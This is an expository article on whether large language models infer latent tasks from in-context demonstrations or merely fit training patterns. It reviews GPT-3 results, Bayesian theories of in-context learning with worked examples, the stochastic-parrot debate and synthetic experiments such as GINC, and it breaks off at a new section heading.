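# Do large language models infer structure from context, or only fit patterns in their training data?

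## What in-context learning is and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. For any passage it receives, it outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The product of these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

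The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers set the weights in a long first stage called pretraining, in which an optimisation procedure goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different texts, or different tasks, occur in that material.

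Once pretraining is over, a user can get the model to do a task without touching the weights, by writing a few examples into the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this one:

> Albert Einstein was German
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
> Marie Curie was

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish", even though the prompt does not state the task. Each finished line is a demonstration, which is an input paired with its output. The latent task is the unstated rule that the lines follow, in this case to give the person's nationality.

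*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called this in-context learning. The term covers prompts that contain demonstrations, an instruction, or both. In the notation of *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li et al., 2023), a model $F_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives demonstrations $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$ and a query $q$, and returns an answer $F_\theta(D,q)$. The weights do not change, so whatever the model gains from $D$ lasts only as long as $D$ stays in the prompt.

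### Why the ability surprised researchers

In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Prompting alone had worked badly. GPT-3's predecessor scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 64.3% on a similar set, TriviaQA, when the prompt contained only an instruction, and 71.2% when it also contained demonstrations. The second score matched the best fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up.

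Nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from demonstrations, and Xie and colleagues point out that such prompts look little like ordinary text. A biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. In the Curie prompt, "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that is rare in real documents. The prompt has a nonzero probability under the training distribution, but it is out of distribution in the sense that this probability is very low. A model that had only matched the statistics of documents might well have continued with Einstein's profession after "German".

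Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on tasks that they thought unlikely to occur in its training text. With demonstrations, it got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. They searched the training data for their 2,000 test sums, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. Well over 1,500 of the correct answers therefore had no matching string, though the search would have missed sums laid out differently, such as in a table. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting to calculate rather than recalling stored answers.

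A second set of tasks used distorted words. GPT-3 recovered words with stray punctuation between their letters 8.3% of the time when given only an instruction, 45.4% with one demonstration and 67.2% with a hundred. It almost never restored words spelled backwards. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appeared to learn such tasks from the prompt, but acknowledged that they could not be certain the tasks were absent from the training data. Alternatively, the demonstrations may only have made clear which of its existing skills the model should use, and the scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

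### Every learner fits patterns

Any system that learns from examples fits patterns in them, so inference and pattern fitting are not mutually exclusive. Learners differ in how they handle cases the examples don't cover.

Suppose an object has three yes-or-no features, so that there are eight possible objects, and a rule sorts them into two classes. There are $2^8=256$ such rules. If a learner is shown the correct class of six objects, four rules remain consistent with those examples. For each of the two unseen objects, two of those rules assign it to one class and two to the other. A learner that gives these four rules equal weight can therefore do no better than chance on either object. The same holds for any number of features and any number of examples short of the full set.

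To do better, a learner must prefer some of the surviving rules to others. Whatever makes it do so is called its inductive bias. The term is neutral, since no learner can generalise without a bias. Completing the Curie prompt also requires one. The Einstein and Gandhi examples fit "give the nationality", but they also fit "give a nationality that ends in -an", a rule that people scarcely notice and that would exclude "Polish".

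Inductive structure is a narrower notion. It means organisation, learned or built in, that lets a model infer a rule for new cases from a few examples. A program that answers every query by copying the label of the most similar stored example has an inductive bias (similar things get similar labels) but very little inductive structure.

The same point answers a common objection, that language models are only models of their training corpus. *Modelling Language* (2024) contrasts them with image compression. A JPEG file is meant to reproduce one particular picture, whereas a language model is trained with the aim of modelling text outside the corpus. This is right about the aim, but the dispute is about how far trained models actually generalize beyond the corpus, which only evidence can settle.

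### Four readings of the same behaviour

At least four explanations are consistent with a model answering "Polish" to the Curie prompt. They can be ordered by how much generalisation they attribute to the model, and they imply different limits to its ability.

| Reading | How "Polish" comes about | Where the ability should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The training text contained "Marie Curie was Polish" and the model reproduces it | At strings that the training text did not contain |
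| Surface statistics | Nationality words often follow "was" in such lines, and "Polish" often occurs near "Curie" | Where the right answer goes against familiar word sequences and associations |
| Inference over seen tasks | The demonstrations indicate which of the tasks met in training is wanted, here name to nationality | At tasks that training did not include, however many demonstrations the prompt holds |
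| Inference beyond seen tasks | The demonstrations pick out a rule from a wider family, or a new combination of known steps | At the edge of that family |

The Curie prompt cannot distinguish between these four accounts, because each could explain a correct answer about such a well-known fact. A harder test might be to ask for each person's nationality spelled backwards. The model could not recall those answers unless someone had published such a list, so success would suggest that it had combined two familiar operations, identifying a nationality and reversing a word.

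One interpretation is that in-context learning is inference over tasks seen in pretraining. Xie and colleagues turned this into a Bayesian theory, in which the model weighs candidate tasks by how well they account for the demonstrations. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call this skill recognition and contrast it with skill learning, in which the model learns from the prompt a function that was not in its pretraining data. They also propose testing whether the model can fit demonstrations generated from a function outside the class used in pretraining.

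It is often unclear whether a task lies outside a model's training data. Small models trained on many linear functions can work out a new linear function from examples in the prompt. Mao and colleagues count this as skill learning, but note that it worked only when the training data and the prompt drew on the same class of functions. The result can accurately be described either as solving a new task, because the coefficients are new, or as another instance of one old task, linear regression. A claim that a model generalises to new tasks therefore means little unless it is clear which family the tasks come from and which members of that family the model has already seen.

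Brown and colleagues expected GPT-3's place on the scale to vary with the task. They thought it learned translation in pretraining and perhaps learned to use made-up words from the prompt. They added that it is unclear how much even people learn from scratch.

### The stochastic parrot and the "String Statistics Strawman"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), is the best-known sceptical statement. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of combination and "without any reference to meaning". On the scale above, this is surface statistics. Older n-gram models predict each word from a handful of preceding ones. They grant that newer models use far longer passages and stay fluent over paragraphs, but they hold that readers supply the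 coherence.

Their main argument is that language pairs form with meaning, but the training data contain only form. Training never involves sharing thoughts with a listener, so they conclude that the model's output cannot rest on communicative intent or on any model of the world (later studies of models' internals have tested this claim). They also note that systems of the time passed tests of language understanding by using accidental cues, and scored lower when researchers removed the cues.

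The argument about meaning largely leaves open whether models infer structure from context, because a person can work out the rule of a symbol puzzle without knowing what the symbols stand for, and a model might do the same. The word "haphazardly" is relevant to generalisation, but the argument that models lack meaning doesn't support it. The behavioural argument is more relevant, although it concerns particular systems and tests.

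Later sceptics argue from linguistics. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of word strings, while human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. The researchers see nothing new in the approach and trace it to 1913, when the mathematician Andrey Markov analysed the alternation of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

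Their paper is a commentary on *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, by the language scientists Futrell and Mahowald (2026). *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints such articles together with responses from other researchers, in this case 25 of them. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, dated 1 April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald call the sceptical argument the "String Statistics Strawman". The straw man is the language model as the sceptics picture it. The reply is aimed at these commentators, above all at linguists such as Bolhuis and colleagues, and does not cite the stochastic-parrots paper.

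Futrell and Mahowald lay the argument out in four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on surface strings.
3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's work of 1957 that the statistics of surface strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language.

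They argue that the conclusion does not follow. A system that learns from strings can still represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sound can represent more than sound. A probabilistic model can also represent hierarchy. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for instance, builds sentences as nested trees and assigns a probability to each rule for building them.

One of their examples shows how inductive bias affects what a network learns. A network trained to turn statements like "The boy is smiling" into questions could learn either of two rules. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The boy who has eaten is smiling", which the word-order rule turns into "Has the boy who eaten is smiling?" In a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, recurrent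 networks (an older design) learned the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the hierarchical rule, so the data alone cannot have determined what the models learned.

The reply is logically valid, and Bolhuis and colleagues do hold the view it attacks. But the four steps leave out their second argument. They cite studies in which language models learned reversed English about as well as normal English, and infer that the models lack the biases that let children acquire human languages. Futrell and Mahowald read the evidence on such "impossible" languages differently. In a 2024 study they co-authored, every altered version of English tested was harder for the models to learn than English itself. They still accept that models and people do not share all their inductive biases. This part of the dispute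 is empirical and remains unsettled.

The reply is also limited as evidence about in-context learning. It removes an objection in principle, but its authors say that whether a given model implements a rich generative system is an empirical question. Their evidence is also about grammar, which a model acquires over all of pretraining. A model could represent English grammar well and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar task from five demonstrations.

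Another commentator, Lupyan (2025), answers the parrot claim directly in *Large language models have learned to use language*. He quotes Bender and Hanna's 2025 restatement of it, that models "only manipulate the form of language", and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are really unable to tell competent language from parroting. This will not persuade anyone who accepts the original argument, because Bender and colleagues had claimed that readers supply the coherence themselves. He is more convincing when he cites measured performance, such as a 2024 study he co-authored in which GPT-4 judged normative grammaticality better than people did.

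### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs about in-context learning describe idealised predictors. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the task in the prompt belongs to the family of tasks that generated the training texts. They use these and some further conditions to derive how the model's predictions improve with more demonstrations. Such a proof shows that a mechanism could produce the behaviour, but it cannot show that a trained model satisfies the assumptions.

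In experiments with small models, the researcher chooses the training distribution and so knows exactly which tasks it leaves out. These experiments are therefore the cleanest way to separate inference over tasks seen in training from inference beyond those tasks. But the models differ from real language models. Mao and colleagues note that most such studies use networks with fewer than six layers and train them directly on pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas a language model learns from running text.

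Researchers can test a full-sized model by changing the prompt and observing the answer. If swapping the labels in the demonstrations changes the output, the model is using the labels. Success on a task supports a more demanding account of in-context learning only when simpler accounts predict failure, which requires a task that is new to the model. When the training data are secret, researchers can only guess whether a task is new. Behaviour alone also can't settle which mechanism a model uses, since two quite different internal procedures can give identical answers on every prompt in a test.

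Studies of internals try to close that gap by altering a component and observing what stops working, which can show that the component contributes to the behaviour. But Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly expressive interpretation method can find structure that is not there.

Researchers can track how an ability develops by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during pretraining. These tests can show that an ability appears suddenly or late. They can also show that two models with the same average prediction error generalise differently, in which case prediction error alone cannot explain how they generalise. Finding that two changes happen together during training is weaker evidence, because one need not cause the other.

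The most direct way to check whether a model is relying on recall or surface statistics is to compare test items with its training data. Researchers can search the corpus for an item, or count how often its words occur together and test whether those counts predict the model's successes. Finding the item shows only that the model could have copied it, and a search can miss paraphrases and other formats, as it could have with GPT-3's arithmetic problems. The method also requires access to the corpus, which in practice limits it to open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published their training data.

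## Theory: in-context learning as inference about a hidden task

Predicting a document well requires inferring something hidden about it, such as whether it is a biography or a recipe. Xie and colleagues propose that a language model that learned to do this in pretraining might make the same kind of inference about a prompt. Their theory covers a predictor that has learned its training distribution perfectly, and much of the difficulty lies in extending it to real, trained models.

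### Documents with a hidden concept

The theory treats documents as the output of a two-step process. The process first draws a concept, which is Xie and colleagues' name for the latent task, from a family $\Theta$ of possible concepts. It then draws the document's tokens from a distribution that depends on the concept. If concept $\theta$ has probability $p(\theta)$, the probability of a document is an average over concepts:

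$$p(\text{document})=\int_{\Theta}p(\theta)\,p(\text{document}\mid\theta)\,d\theta$$

Given the concept, a hidden Markov model generates the text. It moves randomly between hidden states and outputs a token at each one, and its next move depends only on its current state. In a biography, a hidden state could pair a person with an attribute, so that the state (Einstein, nationality) outputs "German". The concept determines how likely each move is. Under one concept, nationality usually follows name and occupation follows nationality, while under another, date of birth might follow name. A reader sees only the tokens, not the states or the concept.

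The best prediction for what follows a prompt combines the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int_{\theta\in\Theta}p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. The prior $p(\theta)$ is how common a concept is in the training text, and the posterior $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$ is the concept's probability given the prompt. If the posterior concentrates on one concept as demonstrations accumulate, the model's prediction approaches the one that concept alone would give, and the model behaves as though it had selected a task.

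The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any model whose probabilities exactly match the distribution of documents, however the model computes them. If documents do have hidden concepts, then fitting the statistics of the text perfectly includes inferring those concepts, and a model that did not infer them would predict worse.

But the same distribution of documents can usually be split into components in many ways, and the identity holds for all of them. The theory's substance comes from two further claims, that the components correspond to recognisable tasks and that the task in the prompt is one of them.

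### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose the training distribution contains two ways of labelling film reviews. One task is "label the sentiment", with a prior of 0.99. The other is "label its opposite", with a prior of 0.01. Labels are slightly noisy, so under the ordinary task a favourable review gets "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1. Under the opposite task the two numbers change places. A prompt now contains $n$ reviews that all carry the flipped label. Each of these demonstrations is nine times likelier under the opposite task than under the ordinary one, and Bayes' rule gives

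$$\frac{p(\text{opposite}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{ordinary}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 9^{\,n}$$

| Flipped demonstrations | Posterior of the opposite task | Probability of a flipped label for the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.888 |

The last column is the posterior predictive probability, which after two demonstrations is $0.45\times0.9+0.55\times0.1=0.46$. It can never exceed 0.9, because the labels are noisy even when the task is certain. The preferred answer changes after the third demonstration. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor, but someone who recorded only the preferred answer would see no effect from the first two and then a sudden change.

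Even if the opposite task had a prior of one in a million, seven flipped demonstrations would be enough to make it the more probable of the two. If its prior were exactly zero, no number of demonstrations would be enough, because zero times $9^n$ is zero for every $n$. The tasks with a prior above zero make up the support of the prior, and this calculation can never lead to a task outside it.

### How the wrong concepts drop out

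In the theory, a prompt consists of $n$ demonstrations, written $S_n$, followed by a query $x_{\text{test}}$, all following one concept, $\theta^*$. Each demonstration has $k$ tokens, the last of which is its output, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. After a delimiter the prompt starts afresh, often with a new person, which produces rare jumps such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Standard theorems on posterior convergence typically assume independent data drawn from the distribution the model has learned. A prompt satisfies neither assumption, so Xie and colleagues had to prove convergence another way.

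They apply Bayes' rule to the posterior predictive and divide every term by the likelihood of the prompt under the right concept. This leaves, for a candidate answer $y$,

$$p(y\mid S_n,x_{\text{test}})\;\propto\;\int_{\theta}p(y\mid S_n,x_{\text{test}},\theta)\;\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big)\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta^*)}$$

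Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the log of the likelihood ratio between concept $\theta$ and the right concept $\theta^*$, averaged over the $n$ demonstrations. For $\theta^*$ itself the ratio is 1, so $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta^*))$ equals 1 for any $n$. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative number for another concept, $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and so does that concept's contribution to the integral. In the review example, the opposite task is the right one, and $r_n$ for the ordinary task is $-\log 9$, about $-2.2$. After four demonstrations, $\exp(n\,r_n)$ for the ordinary task is 1/6,561.

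The ratio also explains why an improbable prompt need not be a problem. If the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" has a probability of 0.001 under every concept, the prompt is very unlikely, but that probability cancels in the ratio. The jump can do harm only when its probability differs between concepts. If a wrong concept gave it a probability of 0.01, every such jump would favour that concept by a factor of ten.

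The distinguishability condition requires the useful evidence to outweigh this kind of distortion:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}\qquad\text{for every }\theta\neq\theta^*$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_j$ on the left measures how much worse, on average, the wrong concept predicts the $j$-th token of a demonstration than the prompt's own distribution does. The terms on the right bound the error from demonstrations starting in unusual places ($\epsilon_{\text{start}}$) and from the delimiters ($\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$). The tokens inside a demonstration must therefore provide more evidence against every wrong concept than the unnatural joins could provide for it.

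Both sides of the condition refer to a single demonstration. Suppose each token contributes 0.3 units of evidence and the two error terms add up to 2. A demonstration then needs at least seven tokens to meet the condition. Adding more six-token demonstrations doesn't help, because the distortion accumulates along with the evidence.

If the condition and the theory's other assumptions hold, the model's most probable answer converges to the most probable answer under $\theta^*$ as $n$ grows, and no predictor can have a lower error rate. If the condition fails for some concept, that concept must predict text much as $\theta^*$ does, so confusing the two adds little error. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues show that this extra error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

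The theory predicts that longer demonstrations should help even if the added text doesn't show how inputs map to outputs. On LAMBADA, a text-completion test, GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short demonstrations, which lengthened the prompt without adding information, gave 69.6%. These differences are in the predicted direction, but they are about one percentage point and have no error margins, so they support the theory only weakly.

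All of this holds only for well-specified prompts, meaning those whose concept $\theta^*$ belongs to the family $\Theta$ used to generate the training documents. Xie and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that a model might handle some unseen concepts if each concept is instead assumed to be built from reusable parts.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The convergence theorem describes the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. Later papers study how fast the posterior converges. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a rate that depends on properties of the pretraining distribution. Like the theorem, it assumes that the true task has a prior probability above zero.

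When tasks have unequal priors, demonstrations can make a prompt more ambiguous, as Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. They define ambiguity as one minus the posterior of the most probable task, and they object to earlier theory that implied demonstrations always reduce it. In the review example, the first two demonstrations of an unusual task leave even an ideal predictor less certain than it was before. Ambiguity rises from 0.01 with no demonstrations to 0.083 after one and 0.45 after two, then falls to 0.12 after three and 0.015 after four.

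In their theorem, let $c$ be the largest ratio between the priors of any two tasks, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how ambiguous the query and the least clear demonstration are on their own. If the delimiters separate the demonstrations cleanly, the part of the error bound due to ambiguity scales as $(c\,\varepsilon)^m$ with $m$ demonstrations, so it goes to zero as $m$ grows when $\varepsilon<1/c$.

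This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so inference can succeed well beyond the threshold. The theorem assumes that the intended task is already the most probable one given any single demonstration. The flipped reviews violate that assumption, because one demonstration leaves the opposite task with a probability of only 0.083, yet Bayes' rule identifies it after three.

### The GINC experiment

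Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning) to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. Each hidden state in the dataset pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table assigns a token to each pair. The tokens are meaningless strings such as "l" or "aw", so a network cannot use facts about famous people. The entity tends to stay the same from one token to the next, while the concept determines how the property changes.

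The training data consisted of 1,000 documents drawn from 5 concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. The researchers trained transformers (the network design behind GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older recurrent design that processes text one token at a time), then tested them on prompts containing up to 64 demonstrations. Both designs were more accurate with more demonstrations and with longer ones, as the theory predicts.

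They also changed the training data or the prompts in three ways to find out what the ability depends on:

- With only one concept in the training data, accuracy stayed flat as demonstrations were added. The theory predicts this, since a predictor with a single candidate has nothing to infer.
- With random transitions, the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but still did not learn in context. Exposure to varied token sequences is therefore not enough.
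- With prompts from five new concepts, a network trained on the original five failed.

The last result is what one would expect of inference over seen tasks, but it is weak evidence about networks in general. All three tests used a four-layer transformer, the weakest model in the study, which reached only about 60% on concepts it had seen. Five concepts are also very few, and a network might need many more to learn what the members of a family have in common.

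The table gives the larger models' accuracies, with 95% intervals, for three vocabulary sizes. Each prompt contains 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each. The figures in brackets are the validation loss, which is the average prediction error on documents held back from training.

| Model | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 ± 5.7 (1.50) | 67.4 ± 4.7 (1.59) | 92.8 ± 1.9 (1.45) |
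| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 ± 7.1 (1.33) | 84.6 ± 3.0 (1.42) | 98.4 ± 0.4 (1.28) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 ± 3.4 (1.33) | 88.7 ± 1.6 (1.43) | 98.1 ± 0.5 (1.28) |
| LSTM | 95.8 ± 1.1 (1.35) | 95.8 ± 1.5 (1.44) | 99.2 ± 1.1 (1.31) |

Xie and colleagues note that, with the smallest vocabulary, going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81.2% to 84.7% at equal validation loss. They suggest that larger models may improve at in-context learning in a way that the loss does not capture. But the intervals for the two accuracies overlap heavily (74.1 to 88.3 and 81.3 to 88.1), and each is based on five training runs. The evidence for a gain is somewhat stronger with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, though those intervals also touch, and there is no gain with 150 tokens.

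The LSTM shows more clearly that two networks can predict documents about equally well and differ greatly in how well they use a prompt. With 50 tokens, its validation loss is slightly worse than that of the 16-layer transformer, yet it is 11 points more accurate, and the intervals are far apart. The researchers think the LSTM's design may suit data from a hidden Markov model. Since the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, the transformer cannot be close to the ideal predictor on these prompts.

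Reordering the same four demonstrations also changed a four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. If demonstrations are independent once the task is known, an ideal predictor gives the same answer in any order, because the product of the likelihoods is the same. However, GINC documents tend to stay with one entity, so even an ideal predictor's answer would depend somewhat on which demonstration came last. The changes in accuracy look large for that explanation, but they do not by themselves show that the model departs from Bayes' rule.

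### Why next-token training should produce inference

The theory so far assumes that a model has already learned the distribution of its training documents. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument for why training should push networks towards inference. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, they call in-context learning a "mathematically inevitable consequence" of succeeding at next-token prediction.

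Their argument begins with the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Averaged over many sequences, the loss at position $\ell$ cannot fall below a floor $h_\ell$, the uncertainty about the token there given all earlier tokens. If the statistics of the source do not change along the sequence, this floor can only fall or stay level as $\ell$ increases. A model that reaches the floor everywhere must therefore predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, and strictly better whenever the additional context carries information. For tosses of a single coin of known bias, earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, so the loss stays flat.

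The claim that in-context learning is "inevitable" depends largely on how Riechers and colleagues define it. They count any fall in loss with longer context, which includes predicting the second chapter of a novel better than the first. Their treatment of mixed sources comes closer to the narrower sense of in-context learning, such as doing a new task after five demonstrations.

Training text is mixed in that each document comes from one source, such as a particular author or genre, and stays with it. The statistics of one document then differ from those of the whole collection (the technical term is non-ergodic). Let $Q(c)$ be the share of documents from source $c$, and let $Q^{(c)}(w)$ be the probability that this source produces the sequence $w$. A model that has reached the minimum loss on the mixture, and is then tested on source $c$ alone, has the following expected loss after $\ell$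 tokens:

$$-\sum_{w,\,x}Q^{(c)}(wx)\,\log\frac{\sum_{c'}Q(c')\,Q^{(c')}(wx)}{\sum_{c'}Q(c')\,Q^{(c')}(w)}$$

The sum runs over contexts $w$ of length $\ell$ and next tokens $x$. Only the tested source appears outside the logarithm. The fraction inside the logarithm is the posterior predictive, which includes every source in the training data, weighted by how common it was. The loss on one task therefore depends on all the tasks the model was trained on.

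The effect is easy to calculate with coins. Suppose one model is trained only on a fair coin and another on three coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and both are tested on the fair coin. The first model always predicts heads with probability 1/2 and has a loss of 0.693, the lowest possible. The second also starts at 1/2, but after one head it gives more weight to the third coin and predicts another head with probability 0.583. Its expected loss is 0.707 after one toss and peaks at about 0.726 after eight, then falls as more tosses show that the coin is roughly fair. Training on the extra coins made the second model worse at first on a coin it had seen in training, even though its inference was perfect.

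Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures with different numbers of coins, and the measured losses followed the predicted curves, including the initial rise. With very many coins, the average excess over the final loss should be about $1/(2\ell)$, so it halves each time the context length doubles. The measurements approached this pattern too. However, without a special token marking the start of each sequence, the transformers did not come close to the predicted loss at the first few positions. The predicted loss is the minimum for every architecture, but a given network may not reach it.

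In another experiment, the sources differed only in one name. Half of the sequences mentioned "Mr. Wonka" and half "Mr. Dursley", surrounded by filler words. A trained transformer predicted the name with low confidence after the first "Mr." and with high confidence once the name had appeared. Transformers can do this with an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. According to the researchers, a recurrent network cannot implement an induction head, yet the one they trained reached nearly the same loss as the transformer at every position.

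This differs from GINC, where the LSTM and the transformers had similar losses but very different accuracies, probably because the researchers tested different things. The Wonka sequences came from the training distribution, so equal loss meant equally good predictions on the test. The GINC prompts were improbable under the training distribution, and a loss averaged over ordinary documents hardly constrains what a network does with them. Riechers and colleagues limit their claims to sequences from the training distribution and leave other sequences for future work.

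### From the ideal predictor to a trained model

Xie's theorem assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* explains that this requires an arbitrarily powerful network, training that reaches the optimum, and performance on new data that is almost as good as on the training sample. No real model meets these conditions, so it matters how well the theory holds when they are met only approximately.

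Write $q$ for the true distribution of text, $p$ for the model's and $h$ for a context. The amount by which the model's loss exceeds the minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]$$

which is the model's average error over contexts, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose that one context in a billion looks like a prompt with demonstrations, and that the model's error on such contexts is 5 units, which is very large. Its overall loss goes up by 0.000000005. A model could thus look almost perfect by its loss and still infer nothing from prompts. The theory relies on an exact fit in the very place where training does least to ensure one. Web pages do contain lists, tables and quizzes that resemble prompts, so the true share may be much higher than one in a billion, but the theory does not supply the figure.

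Jiao and colleagues replace the assumption of an exact fit with a bound on the model's error at every context, including rare ones. The bound applies to a transformer whose width is of the order of $|\mathcal V|^{n+1}$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $n$ is now the maximum length of a document. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and documents of up to 1,000 tokens, $|\mathcal V|^{n+1}$ has more than 4,700 digits. The result shows that the assumption can be derived in principle, but it doesn't help explain why networks small enough to build learn in context.

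A different approach is to measure the shortfall separately. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study prompts in which the task is a numerical function $f$ and the error is a squared difference. For a trained model $M$ and the ideal predictor $M_{\text{Bayes}}$, the expected error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

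The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains because the prompt contains a limited number of demonstrations, and it is the same for every model. Uncertainty about the type of function, such as linear or polynomial, provably disappears exponentially fast as demonstrations accumulate, leaving uncertainty about the particular function. The Bayes gap measures how far the trained model falls short of the ideal. It has a proven upper bound that shrinks as the number and length of the pretraining prompts increase, provided the network also has enough features. If the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the bound grows by an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

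The decomposition frames the problem well, but the theorem establishes less about language models than the paper's title suggests. The bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal weight. It assumes that training finds the best possible parameters and that the training data are prompts in the same format as the test prompts, whereas a language model learns from running text.

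Even a model with no Bayes gap need not carry out Bayes' rule step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as amortised inference, meaning that training does the expensive work once and leaves behind a procedure that the model can reuse on each prompt. A simple case shows what such a procedure might look like. Let each task be a slope $w$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and let the demonstrations follow $y_i=w\,x_i+\text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The ideal estimate of the slope is

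$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

A network that computes this fraction gives the same answers as Bayes' rule without listing candidate slopes or assigning them probabilities. The term $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ controls how much the demonstrations influence the estimate. With noisy data, it pulls the estimate towards zero, the average slope in training. The formula is also a well-known statistical method, ridge regression. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) divides the theoretical literature into work that treats a transformer as an approximation to Bayes' rule and work that treats it as running an algorithm on its context. Both descriptions are correct for a network that computes this fraction.

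The mathematics describes the best possible predictor, which is the target of training. When text has hidden tasks and the prompt's task is among them, this predictor infers the task. A trained model may come close to that predictor on prompts, or it may rely on shortcuts that work well on ordinary text and badly on demonstrations. Only tests on actual models can show which. Riechers and colleagues note that sequences the training distribution never produces contribute nothing to the loss, so two networks could both reach the minimum loss and still respond to those sequences in completely different ways.

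## Theory: how tasks missing from the training data could be solved

As the film-review example showed, a Bayesian predictor cannot infer a task whose prior probability is zero, however many demonstrations it is given. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* extends its convergence theorem to this case and finds that the error no longer shrinks to zero.

GPT-3 solved three-digit sums that were mostly missing from its training text. One proposed explanation is that a model's prior covers combinations of familiar operations, including ones that no training document used. Another is that the prior covers every rule a computer could follow, with more weight on simpler rules. A user can also split a new task into familiar steps, without changing the prior.

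### Tasks built from known operations

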